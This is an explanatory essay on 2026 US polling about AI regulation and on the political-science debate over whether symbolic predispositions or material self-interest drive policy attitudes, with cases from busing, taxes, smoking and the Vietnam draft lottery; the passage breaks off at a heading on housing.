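# Symbolic Politics and Material Stakes in Public Attitudes toward AI Regulation

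## The question, and how public support for AI regulation stands

In 2026, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in the United States told pollsters that they wanted more regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Nearly all the figures below are also from the United States. Political scientists have two main explanations for majorities like these, which they were debating decades before AI became a political issue. One is that people react to political symbols, such as a party, a president or a disliked group like billionaires, out of loyalties and values they acquired long before the issue arose. The other is that people react to what they personally stand to gain or lose.

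Two hypothetical voters show why the question matters. Both tell a pollster that they want "more regulation of AI". The first keeps the books for a small haulage firm and expects software to take over her work within a few years. The second is retired and dislikes the billionaires who own the technology companies. They count the same in the published percentage, but they would change their minds for different reasons. The bookkeeper might stop supporting regulation if she were promised retraining on full pay, or if AI made her job easier for a year. Neither would sway the retired voter, but she might turn against a law if the billionaires supported it, or if a politician she trusts told her that they had written it to suit themselves.

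Voters' views on AI can mix material stakes with other concerns. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a report on an October poll, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who worried first about job losses, including his own, and then brought up the film *Terminator*. They also interviewed a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to prepare her lessons and complained that the government lets AI companies "do whatever they want". The driver's fear of AI extends beyond his job, and the teacher wants AI regulated even though she benefits from it.

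### The basic terms

A policy attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something a government does or might do. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research mainly from North America and Europe, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) distinguish what people think about a thing from how they feel about it and how they act, and warn that none of these translates directly into the others. The review draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. The vast majority of the public opinion questions in it concern what people think. This makes it harder to compare the symbolic and material explanations, because the symbolic one is largely about feeling.

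A symbolic predisposition is a stable, emotionally charged leaning that a person learned early and that a political symbol can evoke. Examples include party loyalty, ideology and feelings toward a group. The retired voter's dislike of billionaires would count if it were old and general, but not if she had formed it last month after reading about a data centre.

Material stakes are the tangible gains or losses in income, job, home, bills or health that a policy or technology brings. People act from self-interest when material stakes for themselves or their household are part of why they hold a policy attitude. The bookkeeper, for example, acts from self-interest only if she wants the rules partly because of the threat to her job.

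Sociotropic concern means judging a policy by its effects on the country as a whole. People often mistake it for self-interest, since both can be about jobs. Dreksler and colleagues found that most people in North America and Europe did not expect AI to replace them in the next few years, while people generally thought it more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it. Someone who worries about other people's jobs but not her own has a sociotropic concern, but a poll question about "jobs" will not distinguish her from someone who fears losing her own job.

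### What "AI regulation" can mean in a poll

Pollsters use "AI regulation" to mean several things. One is AI safety regulation, or rules meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, such as required testing, licensing, incident reports or limits on development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, mostly covers such rules. In it, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release, and 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch.

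People can want the government to help workers without wanting any rules for the AI industry. Fortune (2026) reported a poll by the Milken Institute and Harris in which 80% wanted the government to start preparing workers for AI. In an April 2025 poll covered in The Center Square's *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence*, 13% of registered voters wanted the government to leave the AI industry alone but help people who lose their jobs.

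A third kind of proposal concerns child safety. Boudreau (2026) found in *Big Tech is a Big No in the Battleground* that the messages about technology companies that most concerned people in competitive districts were about harm to children and products that cost people money. A fourth kind would limit data centres, the large computing sites that run AI, and also involves local grievances. Boudreau (2026) reported in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* that most Americans wanted construction slowed or halted, amid worries about energy and water. Some proposals fit none of these categories, such as labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) or government tests for software that decides on loans and insurance claims.

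Some evidence suggests that these demands have different drivers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation of AI, but only 43% supported limits on building data centres, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. Many Republicans must therefore support stricter regulation but not limits on data centres.

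The demands also overlap. The AI Policy Institute asked whether voters would ban a local data centre, and 57% chose the ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules. Only 38% chose it when the alternative came with rules on safety, security, transparency and extreme risks, and with job protections such as retraining. The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters mainly oppose data centres without rules. But support for the ban fell even though the package, as described, did not address electricity or water, the grievances that Boudreau's survey points to. Part of the opposition to data centres may therefore be opposition to AI itself. The package combined so many measures that it is impossible to tell which of them changed people's answers.

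### The main polls of 2026

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the plainest question, whether people want more or less regulation of AI. In a national survey in early October, 66% of Americans wanted more and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. It was 74% among Democrats, 56% among independents, 61% among Republicans, and 57% even among people who said they love the technology. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messages, and its July survey of competitive districts tested criticism of President Trump and congressional Republicans for taking technology companies' money. It has an interest in finding issues on which Republican voters disagree with Republican politicians. Its October summary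 does not name a funder.

The poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported comes from the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Center surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Of these, 64% said AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still distrust the government to slow it, so this question does not measure support for regulation. Another question was closer to policy. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers.

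The commercial firm Ipsos conducts polls for Reuters, another news agency. In their six-day poll of registered voters ending October 5, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Asked about threats to American workers, 84% of voters named AI, ahead of foreign competition (74%), large corporations (73%) and illegal immigration (60%). Both news agencies want stories that other outlets will carry. That may affect which questions they ask and which answers they report first, but it gives them no obvious reason to want high or low numbers.

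The poll on a federal AI agency needs a more careful reading. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported it in the Washington Examiner on 20 July, in *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. The results come from *Common Ground 2026* (2026), by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Nationally, 80% favoured a new agency, including 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. The question listed the agency's tasks, beginning with "monitor new AI programs and try to anticipate potential problems" and ending with enforcing regulation. The national survey of 2,509 adults dates from February, although the results came out in July. The surveys of 11 competitive states and 28 congressional districts, with 19,564 adults in all, took place in May and June.

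The group says that neither it nor its partners advocate policy positions, and its release names the partners but no funder. One partner, Voice of the People, exists to give the public more influence over policy. The project sets out to find agreement between the parties and chose its questions accordingly. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the series used only questions that had drawn support from both parties in earlier surveys. The 80% is therefore good evidence that people like this proposal but weak evidence that the parties agree about AI in general, since a proposal that divided them would not have made the list. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) provides a rough check from another pollster, reporting that 74% of voters in a survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate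 AI.

Two more polls help show how a question's wording affects the answers. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults in February and March whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Verasight, a company that sells survey research, asked 2,840 people how far the government should regulate it (*What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?*, 2026). The table lists these polls with the others, ordered by the gap between the parties.

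| What respondents endorsed | Source and fieldwork | All | Dem. | Rep. | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory safety standards rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June | 78% | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| A federal agency for AI | Program for Public Consultation, February | 80% | 85% | 79% | 6 |
| AI should be "significantly regulated" | Verasight, published April | 57% | 65% | 54% | 11 |
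| More regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October | 66% | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Stricter government regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, October | majority | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb.–March | 65% | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 64% | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| Limits on building data centres | Reuters/Ipsos, October | 56% | 69% | 43% | 26 |

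The samples differ, so a few points here or there mean nothing, but a range from 5 to 26 is hard to put down to sampling. The gap is smallest where the question describes a definite rule or institution. It is large where people judge how things are going, and a question about whether "the government has done too little" invites a verdict on a government led by a Republican president. Somebody who wants to call the issue bipartisan can find a question that makes it look so, and somebody who wants to call it partisan can do the same. (How the parties have moved over time is a separate matter.)

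In Navigator's poll, independents support regulation less than either Democrats or Republicans do. If party loyalty alone explained support, they should fall between the two. One likely reason they don't is that independents follow politics less closely. Verasight found that support for significant regulation rises with political engagement, to 71% among people who vote in primaries. Annenberg did find independents in between, at 72%, but it surveyed only 115 of them.

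Despite these caveats, the evidence for a majority in favor of AI regulation is strong. Navigator leans left, and the AI Policy Institute works to draw policymakers' attention to the risks of advanced AI, but the university polls had similar results. So did Fox News (2026), a May survey of 1,002 registered voters conducted jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm, in which 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation.

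### Motive, strength and cost

A Center Square poll in April 2025 found 64% support for regulating AI, close to Navigator's figure a year and a half later. The pollster, Noble Predictive Insights, included a reason in each answer option, and 33% wanted regulation because they thought AI was a threat to humanity, while 31% wanted it because they thought AI would eliminate many jobs but not threaten humanity. No option covered voters who want regulation because they dislike billionaires, and the jobs option didn't separate people afraid for themselves from people afraid for the country. About 40% of the same sample worried about losing their own job to AI.

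How strongly people hold these opinions is harder to judge. Some answers to any poll are non-attitudes, made up on the spot. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) is a little reassuring here. Pew's chart of its February results has a "not sure" category, which 16% chose, whereas AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. Still, 63% of Pew's respondents thought AI was moving too fast, almost the same share as in AP-NORC's poll. Most of those who were unsure seem to be people who would otherwise have said the pace was about right.

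Opinion looks less firm on particular policies. In the Maryland survey, 77% favoured an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI, including 78% of Republicans. When Fox News asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently, 51% chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. The questions differ, but firm opinions about international rules probably wouldn't shift so far between them. Opinion about who should keep AI safe also varies with the question. The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. When Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, 43% chose the companies and 28% the government. Those who chose the companies may have meant that developers should answer for what they build, which is compatible with strict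 regulation, but the question leaves that open. People can also support a policy without caring much about the issue. In Navigator's October poll, only 21% placed AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress.

Hardly any of these questions mentioned what respondents might have to give up for regulation. Fox News asked voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, and they chose protection by 80% to 19%, but a loss of innovation is less immediate than a more expensive phone contract or a slower diagnosis. David Byler, head of research at Noble Predictive Insights, told The Center Square that people in ordinary jobs see no loss to themselves in regulating AI, so any worry at all is enough to make them support it. If he is right, much of the majority has not yet had to weigh regulation against a personal loss.

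## Symbolic predispositions and the evidence for their weight

School busing in the 1970s, unlike AI regulation so far, visibly burdened some voters and not others. To integrate black and white pupils, American courts and school districts bused children to schools outside their own neighbourhoods. A white mother with a daughter in a public school had a stake in the policy that a childless neighbour did not. If self-interest shaped attitudes to busing, the mother should have opposed it more than the neighbour. David Sears, a political psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues found that parents like her barely differed from anyone else in their views on busing. Much of the symbolic explanation's standing comes from that result.

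### From an early leaning to a policy attitude

In Sears's account, a policy attitude starts in childhood. Long before she can follow a policy debate, a child picks up feelings from her family and surroundings, such as pride in the flag, loyalty to her parents' party or dislike of some group. These feelings stay with her as an adult, even if her income, job or address changes. When a policy is later debated, people discuss it in words and images that work as symbols, such as a party's name or the word "busing". The symbol calls up the old feeling, and she takes whichever side fits it, because people tend to keep their attitudes consistent with one another. She doesn't need to estimate what she would lose under the policy. Sears, Hensler and Speer (1979), in *Whites' Opposition to “Busing”*, describe a pressure to make adult attitudes consistent with "the residues of preadult socialization".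 On this account, a white man who grew up among people who disliked black Americans would oppose busing whether or not he had children.

The symbol has to fit both the feeling and the period. Sears, van Laar and colleagues (1997) argue in *Is It Really Racism?* that few white Americans by then wanted legal segregation back, so old beliefs about racial superiority had little political force, while resentment of "special favours" for black people had a great deal. In white respondents' ratings of politicians in 1986 and 1992, they found some support for the idea that a feeling matters only when something calls it up. Racial attitudes helped predict ratings of Jesse Jackson, a black civil rights leader who had run for president, and of Pat Buchanan, a white candidate with a reputation for ethnocentrism. They had no consistent effect on ratings of Ronald Reagan, George Bush and Bill Clinton,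 which mostly followed party and ideology.

The evidence that people do little calculating is weaker. Mendelberg (2018), in *From the Folk Theory to Symbolic Politics*, connects this claim with psychological research on System 1, the fast, intuitive thinking that relies on habit and association. That research makes the claim plausible, but the busing researchers inferred the lack of calculation from the weakness of self-interest in their results and did not observe people's thinking directly.

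The political scientist Murray Edelman used similar language for a different idea. He studied how leaders' symbols and gestures stir or reassure the public while elites decide who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. Mendelberg gives the example of a New Jersey governor who offered bounties to shark hunters after shark attacks on the state's shore. The bounties would not have prevented attacks, but they signalled that he cared. Edelman was mainly interested in how leaders use symbols, while Sears tries to explain why voters respond to them. Below, "symbolic politics" means Sears's theory.

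### The founding studies

For the busing study, Sears, Hensler and Speer used the University of Michigan's 1972 election survey, part of the series now called the American National Election Studies. Interviewers asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale that ran from busing children to achieve integration to keeping them in neighbourhood schools. The researchers measured white respondents' material stakes by whether they had a child in public school, whether busing was under way or rumoured in their area, and how white the local schools were. They measured symbolic predispositions by whether people called themselves liberal or conservative, and by a racial intolerance scale that added up the answers to eight questions, including whether white people have a right to keep black people out of their neighbourhoods and whether civil rights leaders were pushing too fast.

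Both symbolic measures predicted opposition to busing, while self-interest had no significant effect. People's views on busing strongly affected how they voted for president, but self-interest again had no significant effect.

The sociologist Lawrence Bobo later re-created the analysis in *Whites' Opposition to Busing* (1983), which reports standardised regression coefficients. Each coefficient gives the change in opposition, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in a single predictor while the others stay the same. Racial intolerance and conservatism, both symbolic measures, each had a coefficient of about .20, while the three material measures ranged from .00 to .06. The symbolic measures were therefore much better predictors, but the whole model, including age, education and region, accounted for only 12%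 of the variation in white respondents' attitudes to busing.

In *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980) used the 1976 election survey to repeat the comparison for busing and extend it to unemployment, national health insurance, and law and order. Ideology, party identification and racial prejudice had major effects across these issues, while self-interest had very little effect. In Bobo's re-creation of their model for busing, the coefficients are .23 for racial intolerance and .15 for conservatism, while those for four material measures fall between −.04 and .07.

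The 1980 study also tested whether self-interest mattered more among people who put private concerns above public ones, saw the issue as a major national problem, knew a lot about politics, thought the government would respond to them, or felt able to influence it. None of these traits made a difference. People with a stake in an issue were also not much more attentive to it or better informed about it. This is hard to reconcile with strong self-interest, since someone at risk of losing her job has good reason to find out what the government proposes to do about unemployment.

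Lau and Heldman (2009), in *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy*, returned to two of these issues, guaranteed jobs and incomes and national health insurance, using American National Election Studies data from 1972 to 2004. Symbolic attitudes remained much more important than self-interest throughout. Self-interest was no stronger among people with certain levels of political knowledge, a special concern with the issue, or particular values, group identities or emotions. The researchers did find some evidence that its effect depended on people's social surroundings and the information around them. Perhaps the effect of self-interest depends more on whether anyone connects the policy with a voter's own situation than on the voter's personal characteristics.

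*The American Voter Revisited* (2008) described a scholarly consensus that "self-interest is not a major determinant of issue attitudes or voting choices". Scholars who reject this view quote the line in ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest*. Three decades of surveys make it very unlikely that the finding is a fluke. But the surveys all belong to one series, and if its questions measure material stakes poorly, every repeated analysis has the same flaw.

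### Whether the comparison was fair

The argument from these studies to the power of symbols needs three premises:

1. The surveys measured symbolic predispositions and material stakes equally fairly.
2. The symbolic measures predict policy attitudes far better.
3. Whatever predicts an attitude better is closer to its cause.

If all of these hold, symbols drive policy attitudes and material stakes hardly matter.

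The premise that self-interest was measured fairly is open to doubt, because Sears, Hensler and Speer recorded a person's stakes only as facts about her life, such as whether she had a child in public school. A childless woman who feared that busing would lower the value of her house also had a material stake, but none of their three measures would have captured it. Petrow and Vercellotti contrast this approach with research on "vested interest", in which people support policies that they perceive to be in their own interest. They see the crucial difference between the two literatures as how researchers define and measure self-interest. *Racism, Rational Choice, and White Opposition to Racial Change* (McClendon, 1985) sets out a similar alternative for busing, in which whites opposed it because they believed that it had too many costs and not enough benefits.

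Measures of objective stakes probably understate the material motive, but asking people what they expect to lose probably overstates it. Someone who dislikes black people may readily believe that busing will damage her son's schooling. Sears, Hensler and Speer suspected that most whites were misinformed about how desegregation affected white children's achievement and safety. In a survey, such a false belief would look like self-interest even if prejudice had produced it.

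Standardised coefficients are also hard to compare because they depend on how many people have a stake as well as on how strongly it moves them. Suppose that busing threatens one white respondent in ten and raises opposition in that group by half a standard deviation, which would be a substantial effect. A yes-or-no measure that is true of one person in ten has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the coefficient would be 0.5 × 0.3, or .15, which is less than the .20 for racial intolerance. A strong motive in a small minority can therefore look weaker than a mild one shared by the whole population, and unequal measurement error can distort the comparison further.

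In the busing data, though, the coefficient for living near actual or rumoured busing in 1972 was .00, so small numbers do not explain why self-interest had no effect. Bobo's re-creation measures nearby busing and having a child in public school separately, but a parent has most at stake when both are true. *Who Protests*, an analysis of national and local surveys, answers much of that objection. In those surveys, whites directly affected by busing were no more likely than other whites to oppose it, although personal concerns did determine whether they acted. Sears and Tyler Reny found a similar split over health insurance in a 2020 study. According to PoliSciData, symbolic politics dominated opinion, but self-interest played some part in decisions to buy insurance.

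### Bobo's case for group interest

Bobo saw a more basic problem than the choice of questions about children and schools. He argued that Sears and his colleagues had compared private gain with inherited prejudice and left out group interest, which means judging a policy by how it affects a group you belong to. His example is black opposition to Reagan. Most black voters faced no immediate, tangible threat from Reagan as individuals, but they saw him as hostile to their long-term interests as a group. In the same way, a white person without children could see busing as a threat to white neighbourhoods, schools and social standing.

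Bobo suspected that answers on the racial intolerance scale already reflected this motive. Several of its eight questions were about the civil rights movement, and a white respondent might say the movement was pushing too fast because she thought she stood to lose from it.

Bobo tested whether all eight questions measured a single thing, prejudice. He used factor analysis, a method for detecting groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. If the questions all measured prejudice, a model with one underlying factor should have fitted the answers, but it fitted badly. Bobo divided each model's misfit by its degrees of freedom, a ratio that is around 2 or lower in a good model. The ratio was 23.8 with one factor, 10.0 with two and 2.7 with three. The same three factors appeared in a separate survey from 1974.

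One factor was support for segregation and belief in white superiority. Another was opposition to government action against discrimination in jobs, hotels and restaurants. A third was the view that black people's actions had been violent or had hurt their own cause. The question about civil rights leaders pushing too fast was related to views on government action and black protest, but hardly to support for segregation. Bobo then ran the busing analysis twice, once with the original scale and once with its parts.

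| Predictor of white opposition to busing, 1972 | Original scale | Scale split up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local schools largely white | .04 | .04 |
| Busing under way or rumoured nearby | .00 | −.01 |
| Child in public school | .06 | .06 |
| Conservatism | .21 | .19 |
| Racial intolerance, all eight questions | .20 | – |
| Support for segregation | – | .01 |
| Opposition to government action | – | .10 |
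| Black protest harmful or violent | – | .03 |
| Civil rights leaders pushing too fast | – | .20 |
| Variation explained by the whole model | 12% | 15% |

With the other answers held constant, people who thought that civil rights leaders were pushing too fast were clearly more opposed to busing, but segregationists were no more opposed than anyone else. Bobo found something similar for 1976, when a measure combining that question with dislike of "black militants" had a coefficient of .21, compared with .04 for dislike of black people in general. These results fit poorly with a theory in which opposition to busing stems from dislike of black people.

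Bobo's interpretation is also open to challenge. He had expected three questions to capture perceived threat: whether the movement was pushing too fast, whether black people's actions had hurt their cause, and whether those actions were mostly violent. Only the first predicted anything. Bobo suggests that whites were reacting to the pace and consequences of change rather than the movement's methods. That may be right, but he proposed it after seeing the result, and for 1972 it rests on one question. The 1976 measure is no clearer, because half of it is a rating of how warmly people felt towards black militants, which is at least as good a sign of a symbolic predisposition as of a perceived threat.

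He also found little evidence that private self-interest worked indirectly, by changing people's racial attitudes. In 1972, whites in areas with actual or rumoured busing were slightly more likely to think that civil rights leaders were pushing too fast, with a coefficient of .09. That opinion had a coefficient of .20 on opposition to busing, so the indirect effect was .09 × .20, or less than .02.

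### The reply, and the problem of overlap

In the 1997 paper, Sears and his co-authors used four surveys from 1986 to 1995 to answer their critics. By then they were measuring several kinds of racial attitude separately, and they considered symbolic racism the strongest politically. Symbolic racism is a set of beliefs that discrimination is largely over, that black people should work harder, and that their demands are excessive and their gains often undeserved. In nine analyses of white respondents' views on equal opportunity, federal assistance and affirmative action, symbolic racism had an average coefficient of .39. Dislike of black people averaged .13, negative stereotypes .04 and old-fashioned racism −.01. Among the non-racial attitudes, views on social welfare averaged .16, party identification .06 and ideology .03. Adding symbolic racism to a model that already contained all the other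 variables raised the explained variation by 10.5 percentage points on average.

These results agree with Bobo's on one important point, that support for segregation no longer explained much. Sears's group took this to mean that critics who had found only weak effects of prejudice had looked for outdated forms of it.

Sears and colleagues dealt with group interest only briefly, and they acknowledge that they did not try to address the group-conflict models in detail. In the 1992 survey, how warmly respondents felt towards whites had no bearing on their policy views (the average coefficient was .00). But Bobo's argument requires only that white people feel threatened, which they can do without feeling especially warm towards their own group.

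Another analysis of the same kind would probably not have settled the matter, because both sides were using the same question. Bobo's best evidence of perceived threat was a question about whether civil rights leaders are "trying to push too fast." The same question is an item in two of the 1997 paper's symbolic racism scales, under the heading of excessive demands. A respondent might say yes because she fears for her group's position or because she resents black people, and researchers can't tell which from her answer.

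The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from similar statistics, though their questions differ. Bobo treats his three racial factors from 1972 as distinct, with 25% to 32% of their variation shared (correlations of about .50 to .57). Sears and his co-authors separated attitudes to racial policies into three factors, found average correlations of .52 in one survey and .53 in the other, and take this as a sign of a common racial basis. How closely two attitudes must be related to count as one is a matter of judgement.

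A more serious objection is that the symbolic measures overlap too much with the attitudes they are supposed to explain. In one symbolic racism question, respondents say whether black people should work their way up, as other minorities did, "without special favors". Opponents of affirmative action see it as a special favour, so if someone rejects special favours and also opposes affirmative action, the researcher may have learned only that the person's answers are consistent. The 1979 scale had the same weakness, since two of its eight questions were about whether the federal government should protect black people's rights, and busing was a government policy with the same general aim.

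Sears's group tested this by removing every question that alluded to government help or special favours. The average coefficients fell only from .41 to .38 in the 1986 survey and from .39 to .36 in the 1992 survey. Part of that drop is probably because the shorter scales were less reliable. Reliability, the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences rather than error, fell from .78 to .65 in 1986 and from .76 to .70 in 1992.

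This is good evidence against the crudest version of the charge, but the shortened scales still included questions about whether black people have got less than they deserve and would be as well off as whites if they tried harder. Someone who believes that black people already have what they deserve will see little point in a programme to help them, and it is debatable whether the belief explains her opposition or is merely her reason for it. The ratings of Jackson and Buchanan are more convincing, because rating a politician does not repeat a question about policy. Symbolic racism also predicted views on equal opportunity almost as well as views on affirmative action, with average coefficients of .38 and .41, which supports Sears's case. Guaranteeing fair treatment in jobs involves no special favour, so if overlap between the questions were producing the result, the coefficient for equal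 opportunity should have been much lower.

A cautious reader could instead rely on plain dislike of black people, which has no policy content. Its average coefficient is .13, only a third of the figure for symbolic racism. This probably underestimates the total effect of dislike, because the same analyses included symbolic racism, and some of the effect may pass through it.

Some scholars expected college to weaken the link between racial attitudes and policy views by teaching tolerance and encouraging people to reason from ideology. Sears instead expected education to make people's policy views more consistent with all their predispositions. The correlation between symbolic racism and policy views was .64 among college graduates and .44 among people with no college education, which supports Sears, although the gap mostly disappeared after controlling for other attitudes. The raw difference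 also doesn't answer the objection that the measures of symbolic racism and policy views overlap, because educated respondents may be quicker to notice that two questions are about the same thing and answer them consistently.

### From prediction to cause

Even a measure free of overlap would not show that the predisposition came first. In these studies, people answered the questions about race, ideology and policy as adults, in the same survey. A woman might turn against busing, notice that conservative politicians agreed with her, and only then start calling herself a conservative. The regression would look the same if her conservatism had come from her parents. The predisposition's childhood origin is therefore an assumption, and Bobo concedes that neither his analysis nor those of Sears's group could fully test it.

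The predispositions may also come from material interests. A factory worker might vote Democratic because the party protects his union wages, and his daughter might grow up loyal to the party and become a dentist. A survey would count her loyalty as symbolic, and for her it is, but her family acquired it for material reasons. In 1980, Sears and colleagues considered whether group membership or symbolic attitudes might reflect some form of long-term self-interest, and they could not definitively reject the idea. Bobo goes further and treats conservatism itself as partly a justification of group interests, though he does not test this.

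If self-interest is defined that broadly, almost any attitude can count as self-interested, and no survey could show otherwise. The 1980 study avoided this problem by limiting its main claim to short-term self-interest. The evidence for that claim is strong on the issues Sears and his colleagues examined. Knowing what someone would soon lose under a policy was little help in predicting whether she supported it.

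## What counts as material self-interest and when it matters

The finding that self-interest hardly affects policy attitudes rests on a narrow definition of self-interest. In their 1991 review, *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes*, David Sears and Carolyn Funk say a person has a self-interest in a policy if it will affect her own or her immediate family's material well-being in the short to medium term. Chong, Citrin and Conley (2001), who studied when self-interest matters, describe it in almost the same way, as "the tangible, relatively immediate, personal or family benefits of a policy". Effects that are distant or intangible, or that fall on strangers, don't count, even if people care a great deal about them.

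### Hard cases

A mother might want strict rules on AI because she fears that her seven-year-old son won't be able to find office work in fifteen years. The loss would be material and would fall on her family, but it is too far off to count as material self-interest, which extends only to the medium term. It would count if her son were twenty-one and applying for his first job. "Medium term" is vague enough that researchers could disagree about a son of sixteen.

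Suppose a court translator wants a law requiring courts to use human translators. He acts from self-interest if he expects software to take his own commissions next year. If he has retired and wants the trade to survive, his motive is group interest or attachment to the work. A mid-career translator probably has both motives. One way to separate them is to ask whether he would still want the law if the court guaranteed his pay.

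An engineer with half her savings in an AI company's shares has a self-interested reason to oppose a licensing law that would lower the share price. A nurse close to retirement whose pension fund owns the same shares technically has one too. But if the company makes up 2% of her $50,000 pension and the law would cut the share price by a tenth, she would lose only $100, and she probably doesn't know that her fund owns the shares. Both stakes count as material self-interest, but only the engineer is likely to think about hers when a pollster calls.

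The narrow definition excludes the mother, who fears a real loss to her own family and may well vote on it. It seems odd to deny that she has an interest in the matter. A wider definition would include her, along with people who want to protect their social standing or the prospects of their ethnic group, but it would make the theory harder to test. On the narrow definition, the translator should care less about the law once his pay is safe, and a researcher can check whether he does. If pride in his trade also counts as self-interest, he would count as self-interested whether or not he cared less.

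*BQ Sample Affirmative 1*, a sample speech for school debaters from the National Speech & Debate Association, broadens the definition of self-interest about as far as possible, to "the pursuit of widely-shared goals". By that definition, someone who wants AI regulated to protect humanity would be self-interested, and so would almost everyone else in a poll. The narrow definition is better for comparing explanations, as long as nobody takes "not self-interested" to mean "not afraid of losing anything".

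### The general finding, and taxes, cigarettes and the draft

Sears and Funk reviewed survey research on issues such as busing, health insurance, unemployment and war, and concluded that self-interest usually had little effect on what ordinary people thought. In a typical study from 1978, Lau, Brown and Sears found that Americans with a relative or close friend serving in Vietnam held much the same views of the war as other Americans. Laboratory experiments had often found that personal stakes mattered, but the subjects were mainly college students making decisions about their own daily lives. Sears suggested that public affairs prompt more symbolic thinking than daily life does.

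The review also described exceptions, in which a policy brought large and clear costs or benefits to particular people. Sears had himself studied one of the best known, California's Proposition 13, which about 65% of voters approved in June 1978. It capped the property tax at 1% of assessed value, rolled assessments back to their level of about three years earlier and limited later rises to 2% a year. For a family with a house assessed at $60,000 and taxed at 2.5%, the cap alone would have cut the annual bill from $1,500 to $600. Sears and Jack Citrin found in *Tax Revolt* (1982) that homeowners supported the measure more than renters did, while public employees, whose pay came out of taxes, were more likely to oppose it. Ideology and racial attitudes also mattered, so self-interest added to the symbolic motives without replacing them.

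Donald Green and Ann Gerken found another exception in 1989. Smokers were much more opposed than non-smokers to higher cigarette taxes and to limits on smoking in public. FORRT's *Self-Interest and Public Opinion Toward Smoking Restrictions and Cigarette Taxes*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, lists one replication. In it, Dixon and colleagues (1991) again found that self-interest influenced opinions on both policies, and on several other tobacco issues.

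In 1988 Californians voted to raise their state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack, which cost a pack-a-day smoker a modest $91 or so a year. But smokers paid the tax with every pack, and it was obvious to them where the increase came from. Smoking is also a habit and, for some people, part of how they see themselves, so the difference in opinion between smokers and non-smokers may not be entirely about money and convenience.

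The Vietnam draft provides stronger evidence, because chance decided who had the stake. On 1 December 1969 the government drew birth dates in a lottery to set the order in which it would call men up the following year. Men with low numbers could expect a call, and no one with a number above 195 was ever called. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker 2011) used a survey of high school seniors from the class of 1965, who were questioned before the lottery and again in 1973. It concentrated on 260 men, and the results come from those who had been heading for college. Student deferments had protected many of these men until about the time of the draw.

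Men with low draft numbers had become more opposed to the war and more liberal than men with high ones. They were also more likely to have voted for George McGovern, the antiwar Democrat, over Richard Nixon in 1972, and to have abandoned the party they supported as teenagers. Among men with low numbers, Republicans switched more often than Democrats. The effects of the draft number were larger than those of teenage party loyalty, and they did not depend on whether a man had served. The number made no difference among men who had not been heading for college.

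Party loyalty acquired while growing up is the standard example of a symbolic predisposition, but here a material stake changed it within four years. The timing is also hard to explain on the narrow view of self-interest. By 1973 the draft was ending and the men no longer had much to lose, so an attitude that followed their current stakes should have faded. Their experience seems to have left them with a new predisposition.

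How long the draft lottery's political effect lasted is less certain. According to The New Republic's *The Lottery That Made Some Boomer Men Liberal*, the shift towards the Democrats was permanent, and men with low numbers still had a worse opinion of the war in 1982 and 1997. However, their broader liberalism and general opposition to war weakened with age, and other researchers reported that the draft apparently had no long-term political effects. The sample is also small, and the 1969 draw was not random. Berinsky and Chatfield (2015), who defend the use of draft numbers in political research in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Draft Lottery Numbers*, point out that men born late in the year were more likely to get low numbers. That would distort the results only if men born in December already differed politically from men born in March, which seems unlikely.

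### Homeowners and new housing

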